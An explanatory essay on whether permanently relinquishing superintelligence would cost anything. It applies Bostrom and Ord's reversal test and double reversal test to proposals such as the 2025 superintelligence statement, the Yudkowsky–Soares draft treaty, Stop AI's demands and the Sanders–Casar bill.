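# The reversal test and status-quo bias in arguments for relinquishing superintelligence

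## Relinquishing superintelligence and the claim that nothing is lost

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly outperforms humans in practically every intellectual field. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies say they aim to, and scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to forbid it. Some of them want a delay. Others want relinquishment, a decision never to build superintelligence, and a few add that humanity would lose little or nothing by giving it up.

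That last opinion is open to a challenge that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised in 2006 for debates about human enhancement. Under their reversal test, anyone who rejects both more and less of something should explain why the present amount is best. Whether opponents of superintelligence owe such an explanation depends on exactly what they claim, and the public debate conflates several claims.

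### Three proposals

People use the word "ban" for three different things. Relinquishment has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. A pause is a halt that its proposers mean to end, either after a set time or once certain safeguards exist. A conditional prohibition falls between the two, because it keeps building superintelligence illegal until certain conditions hold, and nobody promises that they ever will.

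Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made an early case for relinquishment in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves, and he thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves, and that escaping into space would leave most people behind. So he proposed to stop developing technologies that were too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which contributed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A reply from the same spring, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed his thoughts about relinquishment as unrealistic. That objection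 concerns whether the world could carry out the policy, not whether the world would be poorer if it did.

The best-known conditional prohibition is much more recent. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* that October, and tens of thousands of people have signed it. They call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories have interpreted this in opposite ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and took it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing for Stuff, presented it as a call for a global ban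 and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his own reading in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The wording allows all three readings because it gives necessary conditions for lifting the prohibition but no sufficient ones. Someone who expects the scientists to agree within ten years has signed up to a delay, while someone who thinks control is impossible has in effect signed a permanent ban. We can't tell from a signature alone what the signatory thinks of a superintelligence that works as intended.

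Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their proposed treaty, published on the book's website as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would bar member states from building superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The treaty would be "of unlimited duration".

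The drafters did not intend this as relinquishment, though it looks like it. In the preamble they oppose building superintelligence "under present conditions". They also note that treaties of unlimited duration do not necessarily last forever, and they leave it to other negotiations to settle how AI development "could eventually continue". Elsewhere on the site, *Why would making humans smarter help?* sketches a route in which biotechnology raises some researchers a step or two above Einstein's level, and those researchers then have years or decades to solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend).

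The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has been blunter. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it would consider it "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence". Four months later, in a footnote to a plan for shutting down frontier AI development worldwide, MIRI (2024) added that never building such systems "would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI's about page now says that all AI development should stop, but only until someone has solved the alignment problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also takes Yudkowsky and Soares to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. Two of the most insistent opponents of the technology are therefore closely associated with an institute that would consider permanent relinquishment a disaster, though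 a far smaller one than extinction.

An American bill of September 2026 combined an immediate pause on advanced AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The version he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled three weeks later would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, but would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Leaders of AI companies also asked for government guardrails in 2026, and some said they wanted to slow down, but slowing down is far from relinquishing superintelligence.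 Bostrom also proposes a pause rather than a ban. For many settings of his models, developers should reach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

These documents define superintelligence differently, which affects whether a ban could avoid losing anything. The signatories of the 2025 statement have in mind systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence for their treaty as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar use both tests. Their press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers any AI that surpasses humans across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system able to destroy humanity would not necessarily be disposed to do so, and the planning and scientific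 skill that would make it dangerous are also what people hope to use. Defining superintelligence by capability therefore leaves open whether a ban would lose anything, as it should, even though giving up a thing that could kill everyone sounds like no loss almost by definition.

### Who argues for "never"

Apart from Joy and the sponsors of the American bill, the clearest advocates of relinquishment are activists. Stop AI, a group that practises non-violent civil resistance, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its central argument is that no experiment could prove that such an AI will stay safe for ever, so nobody should ever build one. It says that hoped-for benefits, such as a cure for cancer or a remedy for climate change, do not justify building without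 proof. This is an argument from risk, and the ban it supports is permanent because no later research could meet its standard of proof. In one sentence of its proposal, the group also says it believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", which would be a reason to refuse even a superintelligence that someone had proved safe.

*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an essay on the news site Truthdig, goes further in this direction. It attacks Yudkowsky and Soares for wanting superintelligence eventually, and gives two arguments for a permanent ban. The first is that nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, so annihilation would follow sooner or later. The second is that even if someone could control a superintelligence, it would bring about the future its enthusiasts dream of, in which digital successors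 take over and our species dies out anyway. On this view, success is no better than failure for anyone who values humanity "as an end in itself", and the money would do more good spent on ecosystems, poverty and health care.

This essay comes nearest to the claim that nothing is lost, but its argument has a gap. The essayist quotes Yudkowsky at length on a posthuman future, which shows what Yudkowsky would like but not that a controlled superintelligence could do nothing else. People who controlled one might ask it to cure dementia and then leave them alone. The essay never argues that a world with that cure and without the digital successors would be no better than ours.

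Part of Joy's essay expresses a milder version of the same idea. He quoted Thoreau's view that a man is rich in proportion to what he can afford to let alone, and suggested that our material needs are limited and that immortality is not the only possible utopia. But he called past growth largely a blessing and expected genetic engineering to bring cures and longer lives. His question was whether more knowledge and more things were worth a high risk of total destruction.

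### "Costs nothing" and "is wiser"

The claim is that a world that permanently forgoes superintelligence is no worse for doing so. That world has to be compared with one in which superintelligence arrived and went well, because nobody disputes that forgoing superintelligence is better than dying from it. The claim also excludes the drawbacks of enforcement, which may be considerable. Joy expected a loss of privacy and freedom of action, and Stop AI prefers even a collapse of infrastructure to human extinction.

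A different claim is that relinquishment is the wiser policy, given the risks. The usual way to judge this claim is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller can pay £10 extra to make a £40 train ticket refundable, and there is a one-in-five chance that she will have to cancel. The refund is worth £8 to her on average, so she does better to decline it. Declining will still cost her £40 if she has to cancel, even though it was a sensible choice.

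Write R for the value of a future without superintelligence, S for the value of a future in which it goes well, D for disaster, and p for the probability of disaster. The two claims are then:

- Relinquishment is wiser: R > (1 − p)S + pD
- Relinquishment costs nothing: R ≥ S

If R is at least as good as S, and better than D, relinquishment is wiser at any risk above zero. The inference does not run the other way. S may be enormously better than R, and relinquishment still the right choice, if p is high enough or D bad enough. (Someone might also say that the two futures are too unlike to rank, so that neither is worse. That defence needs an argument of its own.)

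Bostrom's simplest model illustrates how never launching superintelligence can be the wiser choice and still involve a loss. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives the longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97%. At a risk of 98%, launching yields 28 expected years against 40, so by this measure never launching is wiser. But it still gives up a 2% chance of 1,400 years, and anyone who claims that nothing is lost would have to hold that 1,400 years are no better than 40. The model is crude, since it counts only the life-years of people now living and takes the medical success for granted, but neither simplification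 affects the logical point.

Many supporters of a ban claim only that it is wise. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, told its sponsors that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and that nobody should be playing such games. He accepts that S is very large and still wants the ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who also supports a ban, called it a positive change "for the foreseeable future". This is a modest claim, since the law would have no end date.

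An intermediate position is that the loss would be small because lesser AI could supply most of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* includes a version of this view, that AI tools could help people flourish and solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence. If that is right, S shrinks toward R. It would reach R only if the tools could eventually do everything worthwhile that a superintelligence could do. That is a forecast about technology, and there is little evidence either way.

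### Bioconservatism and status-quo bias

The fullest philosophical case for keeping human capacities as they are comes from an older dispute over biotechnology. Bioconservatives oppose using technology to alter or surpass those capacities, on grounds of human nature, dignity or prudence. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, argued against cloning that deep repugnance can express a wisdom people cannot fully put into arguments. Francis Fukuyama feared that biotechnology would change the shared human nature on which equal rights rest. Michael Sandel argued that the wish to enhance children shows a drive to mastery and a failure to appreciate life as a gift. Jürgen Habermas worried that a person whose parents had designed her genes could no longer see herself as the sole author of her own life. All four wrote about changes to people, and a superintelligence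 need not change anyone's genes, so their arguments do not automatically apply to it. But opponents of superintelligence share their view that something in the present human condition is worth keeping even when something more capable is available.

Critics suspect such views of status-quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state. Psychologists have studied this tendency in experiments, but people can also have good reasons to prefer what exists. For example, a man may stay with his electricity supplier because he has compared the tariffs, or because switching would cost him more than it saved. His choice shows bias if he would never have chosen this supplier afresh, has nothing to fear from switching, and stays only because it is the one he has.

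One good reason would be that the present amount of something is a local optimum, meaning that any small change, up or down, makes things worse. When a radio is tuned to a clear station, a slight turn of the dial either way brings static. A listener who can make only slight turns is right to leave the dial alone, even though a better station may lie further along the band. Similarly, if the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, that is a reason to avoid small changes in either direction, but it doesn't tell us whether a change as large as superintelligence would be worse.

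## How the reversal test works

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argued that many objections to raising human intelligence depend on the claim that its present level is a local optimum, although hardly anyone who objects makes that claim. They argued that if objectors can't defend it, we should suspect them of status-quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent. They imagine it as genetic engineering, but the argument would be the same for any other technology. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, and leave open whether some moral rule might forbid the technology regardless of its consequences.

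We can't calculate whether making a population cleverer would be good, because we don't know what that population would do over the next century. Even with a complete forecast, we might disagree about whether the outcome was good. Bostrom and Ord think this predicament is common. People marry and support large social reforms without any scientific way of working out the long-run odds, so they have to rely partly on intuition, which bias can distort.

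Critics of enhancement had suggested that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Some doubted that there would be any benefit if everyone improved, and one asked what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everybody could go there. Supporters may suspect these critics of a bias against the new, and the critics could equally accuse them of the opposite bias. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to settle such disputes without relying on these accusations.

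### The test step by step

Suppose a town library lends books for three weeks. Someone proposes four weeks, and a member objects that people would wait too long for popular titles. To apply the reversal test, we ask her whether two weeks would be better. If she says yes, she thinks the present period is already too long, and we have no reason to suspect her of favouring it because it is the rule. If she says that two weeks would also be worse, because people couldn't finish their books, she needs to explain why three weeks is best. Perhaps the librarians once tried other periods and got more complaints. If she has no good explanation, she may be defending three weeks merely because it is the rule.

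She gave a reason against each change, but those two reasons don't show that three weeks is best. Longer loans always mean longer waits, and shorter loans always mean more unfinished books. Both facts would be just as true if the library lent books for five weeks. She also needs some reason to think the two considerations balance at three weeks.

The test begins when someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. We then ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall. If she thinks it would, it is up to her to explain why no change in the quantity would improve matters. Bostrom and Ord say that if she can't, "we have reason to suspect" her of status-quo bias.

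For intelligence, the reversed question is whether safely lowering everyone's intelligence would be good. Most people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. They may fear that cleverer people would build deadlier weapons, but they don't want to make people duller to make weapons less deadly. They therefore need to explain why the present level is better than both a higher and a lower one.

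### Why the present value would be a coincidence

V(x) is how good the consequences are when a quantity has the value x. Bostrom and Ord draw V as a wavy line with a few peaks, which are its local optima. From any point on a slope, a small change in x in the uphill direction improves the consequences.

Most quantities have far more possible values than peaks. Suppose a quantity has a hundred possible values and three of them are peaks. If nothing has steered it towards a peak, the chance that its present value is one is 3%. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who thinks we are at a peak should give a reason.

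The proviso matters because people and natural processes often do bring quantities to their best level. If someone adjusts the shower until the water is comfortable, it is no coincidence that the temperature is right. An opponent of enhancement could likewise describe a process that would have brought human intelligence to its best level. Nobody chose that level, so the obvious candidate is natural selection.

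Bostrom and Ord themselves give a case in which the present value is certain to be the best one. If a person's welfare is exactly average, either raising or lowering it would make her society less equal. Judged only by equality, her present welfare is best because we picked her for being average.

Suppose that only the wealthy could afford to become more intelligent, and that someone objects because inequality would grow. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, which would reduce inequality. Few people would say yes. An objector who says no accepts that preserving the intelligence of the wealthy can be worth some inequality, so she has to explain why increasing their intelligence could not be.

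This reasoning concerns small changes, and Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large ones.

### What follows when there is no answer

If someone opposes changing something in either direction and can't explain why, we have reason to suspect bias, and the burden of proof shifts to them. This doesn't show that either change would be good, just as a man's keeping his old car out of habit doesn't show that another car would be more reliable.

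We also can't tell which change would be an improvement just from learning that the present value is not a peak. Bostrom and Ord get the direction from the objector's own opinion that lowering intelligence would be bad. If we are on a slope, and a small decrease in intelligence makes things worse, a small increase must make them better. This inference is sound if V is a smooth curve, but the objector can escape it by changing her mind about the decrease. After thinking about weapons for longer, she might decide that a slightly duller humanity would be safer, which would be an unusual opinion but not status-quo bias.

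Bostrom and Ord sometimes claim that the test does more than raise a suspicion of bias. After rejecting the best answers they can think of, they say that the "indictment of status quo bias stands" against anyone who can't pass the test in some other way. They also infer that if people change their considered judgements after taking the test, bias must have affected their earlier ones. But someone might change her mind only because she couldn't think of a good reply, even if one exists. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* similarly argues that people's habits of decision may contain practical wisdom that nobody has identified, so failing to state a reason for leaving things alone is not indisputable evidence of a mistake. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof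 they impose, and that they overlooked a way to meet it.

### Four possible answers

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways in which an opponent of enhancement might meet the challenge:

- Evolutionary adaptation: natural selection has already brought the quantity to its best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Transition costs: a different value would be better, but getting there would cost more than it is worth.
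- Risk: the change might bring small gains or very large losses, so it is prudent to leave things alone.
- Person-affecting ethics: only benefits to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we decide, give us reasons to act, so we have no general reason to create people who would have better lives.

Only the evolutionary answer implies that the present value is a local optimum. Someone who gives one of the other three can admit that a different value would be better and still oppose the change. Bostrom and Ord accept that each answer could succeed for some quantities, but think that all four fail for intelligence.

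Bostrom and Ord respond to the person-affecting answer by arguing that enhancement could benefit people who already exist. Practically everyone agrees that it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence would be bad for us, a small gain should be good for us, unless we already have exactly the right amount. People alive today could also gain from having cleverer children, who might find more cures and provide better for them in old age. This reply is weaker for very large enhancements, which might change someone so much that she became a different person. But Bostrom and Ord point out that children also change profoundly as their minds grow, and we don't think growing up is bad for them.

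"The Reversal Test" illustrates transition costs with the American reluctance to adopt the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but switching might be so expensive that the United States is better off keeping its current units. Someone can therefore defend keeping feet and pounds without claiming that they are the best units.

Raising intelligence would have its own transition costs. Schools might have to redesign their curricula for quicker pupils. Lawmakers keep tax codes and other regulations somewhat crude because complicated rules are hard to learn, and they might want to reconsider that tradeoff for a population that learned faster. Some games would become too easy. Parents of ordinary ability might have trouble bringing up much cleverer children.

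Bostrom and Ord reply that such disruption would happen once, while the benefits would be permanent. If a change causes a one-time loss of 100 units and brings 5 units of benefit every year, the benefits make up for the loss in 20 years, and everything after that is gain. They also think the disruption is easy to exaggerate. Schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. Nobody would have to make the tax code more complicated, and new games are easy to invent. Some parents already have children much cleverer than themselves, and despite occasional difficulties, nobody concludes that it would have been better overall if those children had been less talented.

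A large one-time cost can still outweigh a permanent benefit if the benefit is slight or very slow to arrive. The United States would bear the cost of its changeover only once, for example, yet Bostrom and Ord call it unclear whether the country should switch. The sizes of the cost and the benefit therefore have to be compared, and they admit that nobody could do this exhaustively for intelligence. People would fall back on intuition again, which status-quo bias could also distort, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of the test.

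### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should surely take it.

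Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. People's brains will gradually recover, and since the effect of the therapy is permanent, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for people to pour poison into the water or have brain surgery to keep their intelligence where it is.

Suppose the present level of intelligence is 100, the poison takes away 5 points, and the therapy adds 5. With both at work, people stay at 100. When the poison is gone, they rise to 105, the same level they would have reached by taking the therapy without ever being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord argue that the consequences are equivalent. If it is good to let people rise to 105 after the poisoning, it is good to raise them to 105 in a world like ours, where nobody has poisoned the water.

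The double reversal test applies the same reasoning to other quantities. Suppose someone thinks a quantity should neither rise nor fall. We ask her to imagine that a natural factor is about to move it, and to say whether it would be good to offset the movement. If she says yes, we ask her to imagine that the factor is about to vanish, and to say whether it would then be good to undo the offsetting change. If she says no, Bostrom and Ord see a strong prima facie case (one that holds unless somebody finds a good objection) for making that change even when no natural factor is at work.

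The story is useful because "status quo" has two meanings. It can mean the present value of the quantity, here an intelligence of 100. It can also mean whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Normally these coincide, but the poison separates them:

| Situation | Level if nobody intervenes | How to stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 100 | Do nothing |
| Poison arrives | 95 | Take the therapy |
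| Poison leaves after the therapy | 105 | Poison the water again |

Someone who thought that 100 was the best level would take the therapy and later want to put poison back in the water. Someone who thought that people should never interfere with their intelligence would refuse the therapy and let everyone fall to 95. Most of us would take the therapy and leave the water alone afterwards, so we don't consistently hold either view. Both views recommend doing nothing when there is no poison, so we can easily oppose enhancement in that situation without noticing that we would reject both views in the poisoning case.

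Bostrom and Ord think the double test already accounts for all four answers. When the poison leaves, people face the same rise, from 100 to 105, that opponents of enhancement want to prevent. If evolution had made 100 the best level, the rise would do harm. Schools would have to change their curricula, and a cleverer population might be dangerous in ways nobody foresaw. The people whose intelligence rises already exist, so a person-affecting view gives no reason to ignore the benefit to them. Anyone who judges that stopping the rise would be wrong, all things considered, has in effect decided that these considerations don't outweigh its benefits.

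The two situations differ in some ways. People who had lived with the therapy for years might feel less uneasy about it, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this would matter much. Someone might also fear that enhancing people directly would set a precedent for further enhancement. In response, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, which leaves people far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point in the series people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. They accept that raising intelligence may differ morally from allowing it to rise, but that difference does not concern consequences.

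A sceptic could reply that our judgement about the departing poison may also reflect a bias. By then people will reach 105 if nobody intervenes, so a preference for leaving things alone would favour 105. Besides, the ways of staying at 100 in the story are unpleasant, whereas in our world we can stay there without doing anything. A fairer version would replace the poison and the surgery with a free, harmless additive that kept everyone at 100. Most people would probably refuse the additive too. Their refusal would be hard to reconcile with a firm belief that 100 is best, but it might show only that they care more about not interfering than about the exact level. That would weaken the case against enhancement without establishing that 105 is better.

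### Height, parental control and lifespan

Someone can oppose a change and still pass both tests. Bostrom and Ord's example is an intervention that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so changing it would cost something, and there is no obvious benefit if everybody grows by the same amount. These costs are a good enough reason to reject the change. The double test gives the same result. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be worth giving them growth hormone, but once the threat had passed we might well stop giving it. We would undo the offsetting change, as we would not in the case of the poison. (Bostrom and Ord don't mean the example to be realistic, since people have in fact been growing taller because of better nutrition, which is good for them.)

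The critic who asked about Oxford and Cambridge was treating intelligence like height, as only a way of getting ahead of other people. If that were right, nobody would gain when everyone became cleverer, and even small transition costs would be a sufficient objection. Bostrom and Ord disagree because intelligence also helps people cure diseases and solve other problems, and those benefits don't disappear when everyone shares in them.

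Michael Sandel may pass the test in another way. He objects to genetic enhancement partly because parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting children whose qualities they did not choose. Bostrom and Ord apply the test by asking whether it would be better if parents had less control over their children's traits than they do now. They think Sandel would say yes. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, supports this reading. He grants that genetic enhancement is similar in spirit to the way many parents already push their children to become sporting champions or manage their academic careers. Defenders of enhancement use this similarity to argue that enhancement is acceptable. Sandel concludes instead that there is something wrong with this kind of upbringing, which he calls "an anxious excess of mastery and dominion". He still wants parents to treat their children's illnesses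 and develop their talents, so he is not against all control. But he thinks parents already have too much, so he can hardly be accused of status-quo bias.

Passing the test does not show that Sandel is right, and he passes only because the quantity being tested is parental control. If we asked him about the average intelligence of children, he would need a different answer. He might say that he objects to the attitude of parents who set out to design their children, not to cleverer children as such.

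Some opponents of superintelligence could pass the reversal test as Sandel does, in their case by wanting less machine intelligence than there is now. Stop AI takes this position, since it wants governments to destroy today's most capable models. Someone who is content with today's models but opposes more capable ones cannot give this answer.

Bostrom and Ord's clearest example of an unanswered challenge is in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. After listing many worries about longer lives, the council members raised the reversed question themselves. They wrote that if too long a life might be worth less, perhaps "we have already gone too far in increasing longevity" and should undo some of the past century's gains if we could. They then said they did not want shorter lives, but did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal either.

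Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject at this point. It remarked that average life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had changed little. This might explain why its members welcomed the earlier gains, which came largely from preventing early deaths, but worried about extending the maximum. But the question also applies to the maximum. If both a longer and a shorter maximum would be worse, the council should have explained why. Bostrom and Ord would also apply the double reversal test. Suppose an environmental hazard threatened to shorten healthy lives, and doctors offset it by slowing aging. When the hazard disappeared, would it be good for everyone to take up heavy smoking so that they lived no longer than before?

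Bostrom and Ord would have wanted to know whether the council members, if they had pursued the matter, would have come to favour a shorter maximum lifespan, declared the present one exactly right, or come to welcome longer lives. The council had the beginnings of an answer when it praised a life long enough for people to know their grandchildren but not so long that their descendants become strangers. To pass the test on these grounds, it would have had to explain why it is better for three or four generations to be alive together than five.

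## The case that forgoing superintelligence is a loss

If superintelligence could lengthen lives as much as its supporters hope, giving it up would mean losing many years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive is still on course to die within decades.

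### Goods forgone and harms that continue

According to Bostrom, a superintelligence that worked as intended could bring:

- cures for all diseases, including treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's or kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy
- rejuvenation therapies that return worn joints and clogged arteries to a youthful condition
- advice on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, and help in avoiding wars
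- defences against new bioweapons and other emerging dangers

Without superintelligence, people would go on dying at something like the present rate, and widespread suffering among humans and animals would continue. Humanity would also remain exposed to catastrophes unrelated to AI, and Bostrom thinks this risk will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly not stay well without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe.

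The loss from a ban includes only the lives that superintelligence would have saved and nothing else would, so it can't be read directly from the figure of 170,000. Suppose superintelligence would end death from disease and ageing in 2050, and ordinary research would do the same in 2200. The ban would then add 150 years of such deaths, or roughly 9 billion at today's rate if we ignore accidents and violence. That is an enormous loss, but much smaller than it would be if ordinary research never succeeded.

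AI short of superintelligence might reduce the loss further. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than humans, and building powerful, trustworthy tools instead. Such tools could plausibly supply some of the goods on Bostrom's list, though probably not all. Searching for a cancer drug is a fairly well-defined task, and a specialised system might do it as well as a superintelligence would. Foreseeing the consequences of a world-scale decision is harder to do without general intelligence, because it takes good judgement about economics, politics, technology and much else at once.

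Some people who want to stop superintelligence accept that doing so would involve a loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing it, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. The paper lists as one drawback that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". Relinquishing superintelligence would permanently forgo at least as much.

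Success would have drawbacks too. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers what life would be like if people built superintelligence safely and used it well. Nobody would need human labour for practical purposes. Bostrom compares us to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and may have no idea what to do with it. An opponent of superintelligence could argue that losing the need to work would cancel the gains, but the loss would have to be bad enough to cancel all of them. A carpenter might be sorry that nobody needed his chairs any more, yet gladly accept this if the same machines had cured his wife's dementia. A society that controlled a superintelligence could also use it for medicine and leave chair-making to people.

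### The reversal argument

Anyone who still says that nothing would be lost must think that the benefits of solving more problems would come with harms at least as great. We can examine this view with the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human cognitive enhancement, and nobody seems to have published a full application to machine superintelligence, so we have to reconstruct the argument.

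We first need a quantity to vary. One candidate, though not the only one, is the world's capacity to solve problems, meaning everything that people and their machines can jointly work out. The argument is then:

1. Raising this capacity by means of a safe superintelligence would make the world worse, or at any rate no better.
2. Lowering it would make the world worse.
3. If both are true, the present capacity must be at or near a peak.
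4. Nobody has given a good reason to think that it is.
5. So we have reason to suspect that people accept premise 1 because of status-quo bias.

Premise 1 is about a safe superintelligence because the claim that nothing is lost concerns a future in which things go well. The argument doesn't apply to someone who opposes superintelligence only because it might kill us, since she doesn't accept premise 1.

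Premise 2 is hard to deny. If half the world's medical laboratories closed, few people would think the world had improved, even though some of those laboratories might one day have produced a dangerous virus.

An opponent might prefer the weaker version of premise 1, on which more capacity would do neither good nor harm. A man with four pairs of winter gloves gains nothing from a fifth, but he also loses nothing if he leaves one pair on a train. Similarly, if the world already had more capacity than it could use, we could close some of the laboratories without regret. Someone who thinks that we would miss them, but that additional ones would be useless, has to believe that we have just enough, which would be as much of a coincidence as being exactly at a peak.

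The weakest part of the argument is premise 3. Adding a cup of salt to a soup would ruin it, and taking out a pinch might make it bland, but one more pinch might still improve it. Similarly, if a superintelligence would make the world worse and a small loss of capacity would too, the best level of capacity may lie anywhere between slightly below the present level and just short of superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord make the same point about large changes in general, arguing that a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

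We can repair the argument by imagining that capacity rises a little at a time and that each new system is as safe as the last. The opponent then has to say at which step the world would start to get worse. If she names the first step, she faces the original challenge. If she names a later one, we can't accuse her of favouring the present level, because she admits that a higher one would be better. She can even maintain that we would lose nothing by banning superintelligence, if lesser AI can take us to the level she thinks best. But she has to explain what would go wrong beyond that level if the systems stayed safe.

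The reversal argument is therefore most forceful against people who would stop at today's level. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why we could not accept a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years and nobody ever develops AI of human-level generality. In that world, narrow AI either never advances much beyond "where it is today" or is subject to bans and limits. Anyone who thinks such a world would lack nothing should explain why today's narrow AI is good enough for the next ten millennia. If they had written the same words in 2010, they would have had to do without the programs that now predict the shapes of proteins. (H.F. later decided that permanently stalling technological progress was unrealistic, which is a separate question from whether it would be desirable.)

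Even the repaired argument gives us only a reason to distrust the opinion that nothing would be lost. The evidence that something would be lost has to come from the goods we would forgo, and Bostrom and Ord think we may not yet be able to imagine the most important ones.

### Goods that nobody can foresee

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of ours with brains about a third the size of a modern human's, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. In an interview for the podcast Bioethics Bites, Bostrom said the tribe might have predicted better hunting and more bananas, but not literature, music or humour, which we now count among the best things in life. He thinks it would be presumptuous to suppose that we, unlike them, can anticipate every important benefit of greater intelligence.

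One objection is that we are judging our own case. We have human minds, so naturally we value what human minds enjoy. Suppose one brother joins a strict monastery, another joins the army, and ten years later both are glad they did. Each may have come to value the life he chose because he has lived it, so his satisfaction is weak evidence of which choice was better. Similarly, if Australopithecus had evolved into creatures that cared only about digging tunnels, those creatures might now pity their ancestors for having so few tunnels.

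John Stuart Mill, from whom Bostrom and Ord take the phrase "higher pleasures", thought we should settle such comparisons by asking people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure. Nobody has been both an Australopithecus and a human, and the closest experience we have is growing up. Most adults remember being six, and few would want to return permanently to a six-year-old's understanding. This gives our hindsight some weight, but not much, because a child and an adult differ less than an Australopithecus and a human do.

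A different objection is that it is too early to judge. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) disputes the premise that general intelligence is obviously valuable, because it also creates new ways for a species to destroy itself, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Australopithecus lasted around two million years, and our species has existed for about 300,000. If we kill ourselves in the next century, the tribe that voted against greater intelligence might seem to have been right. How seriously we should take this objection depends on how much survival matters compared with what a species does while it survives. A short history with music could be better than a long one without it. In any case, someone who concludes that intelligence has done more harm than good should also be willing to consider having less of it. She would then reject premise 2 and pass the reversal test.

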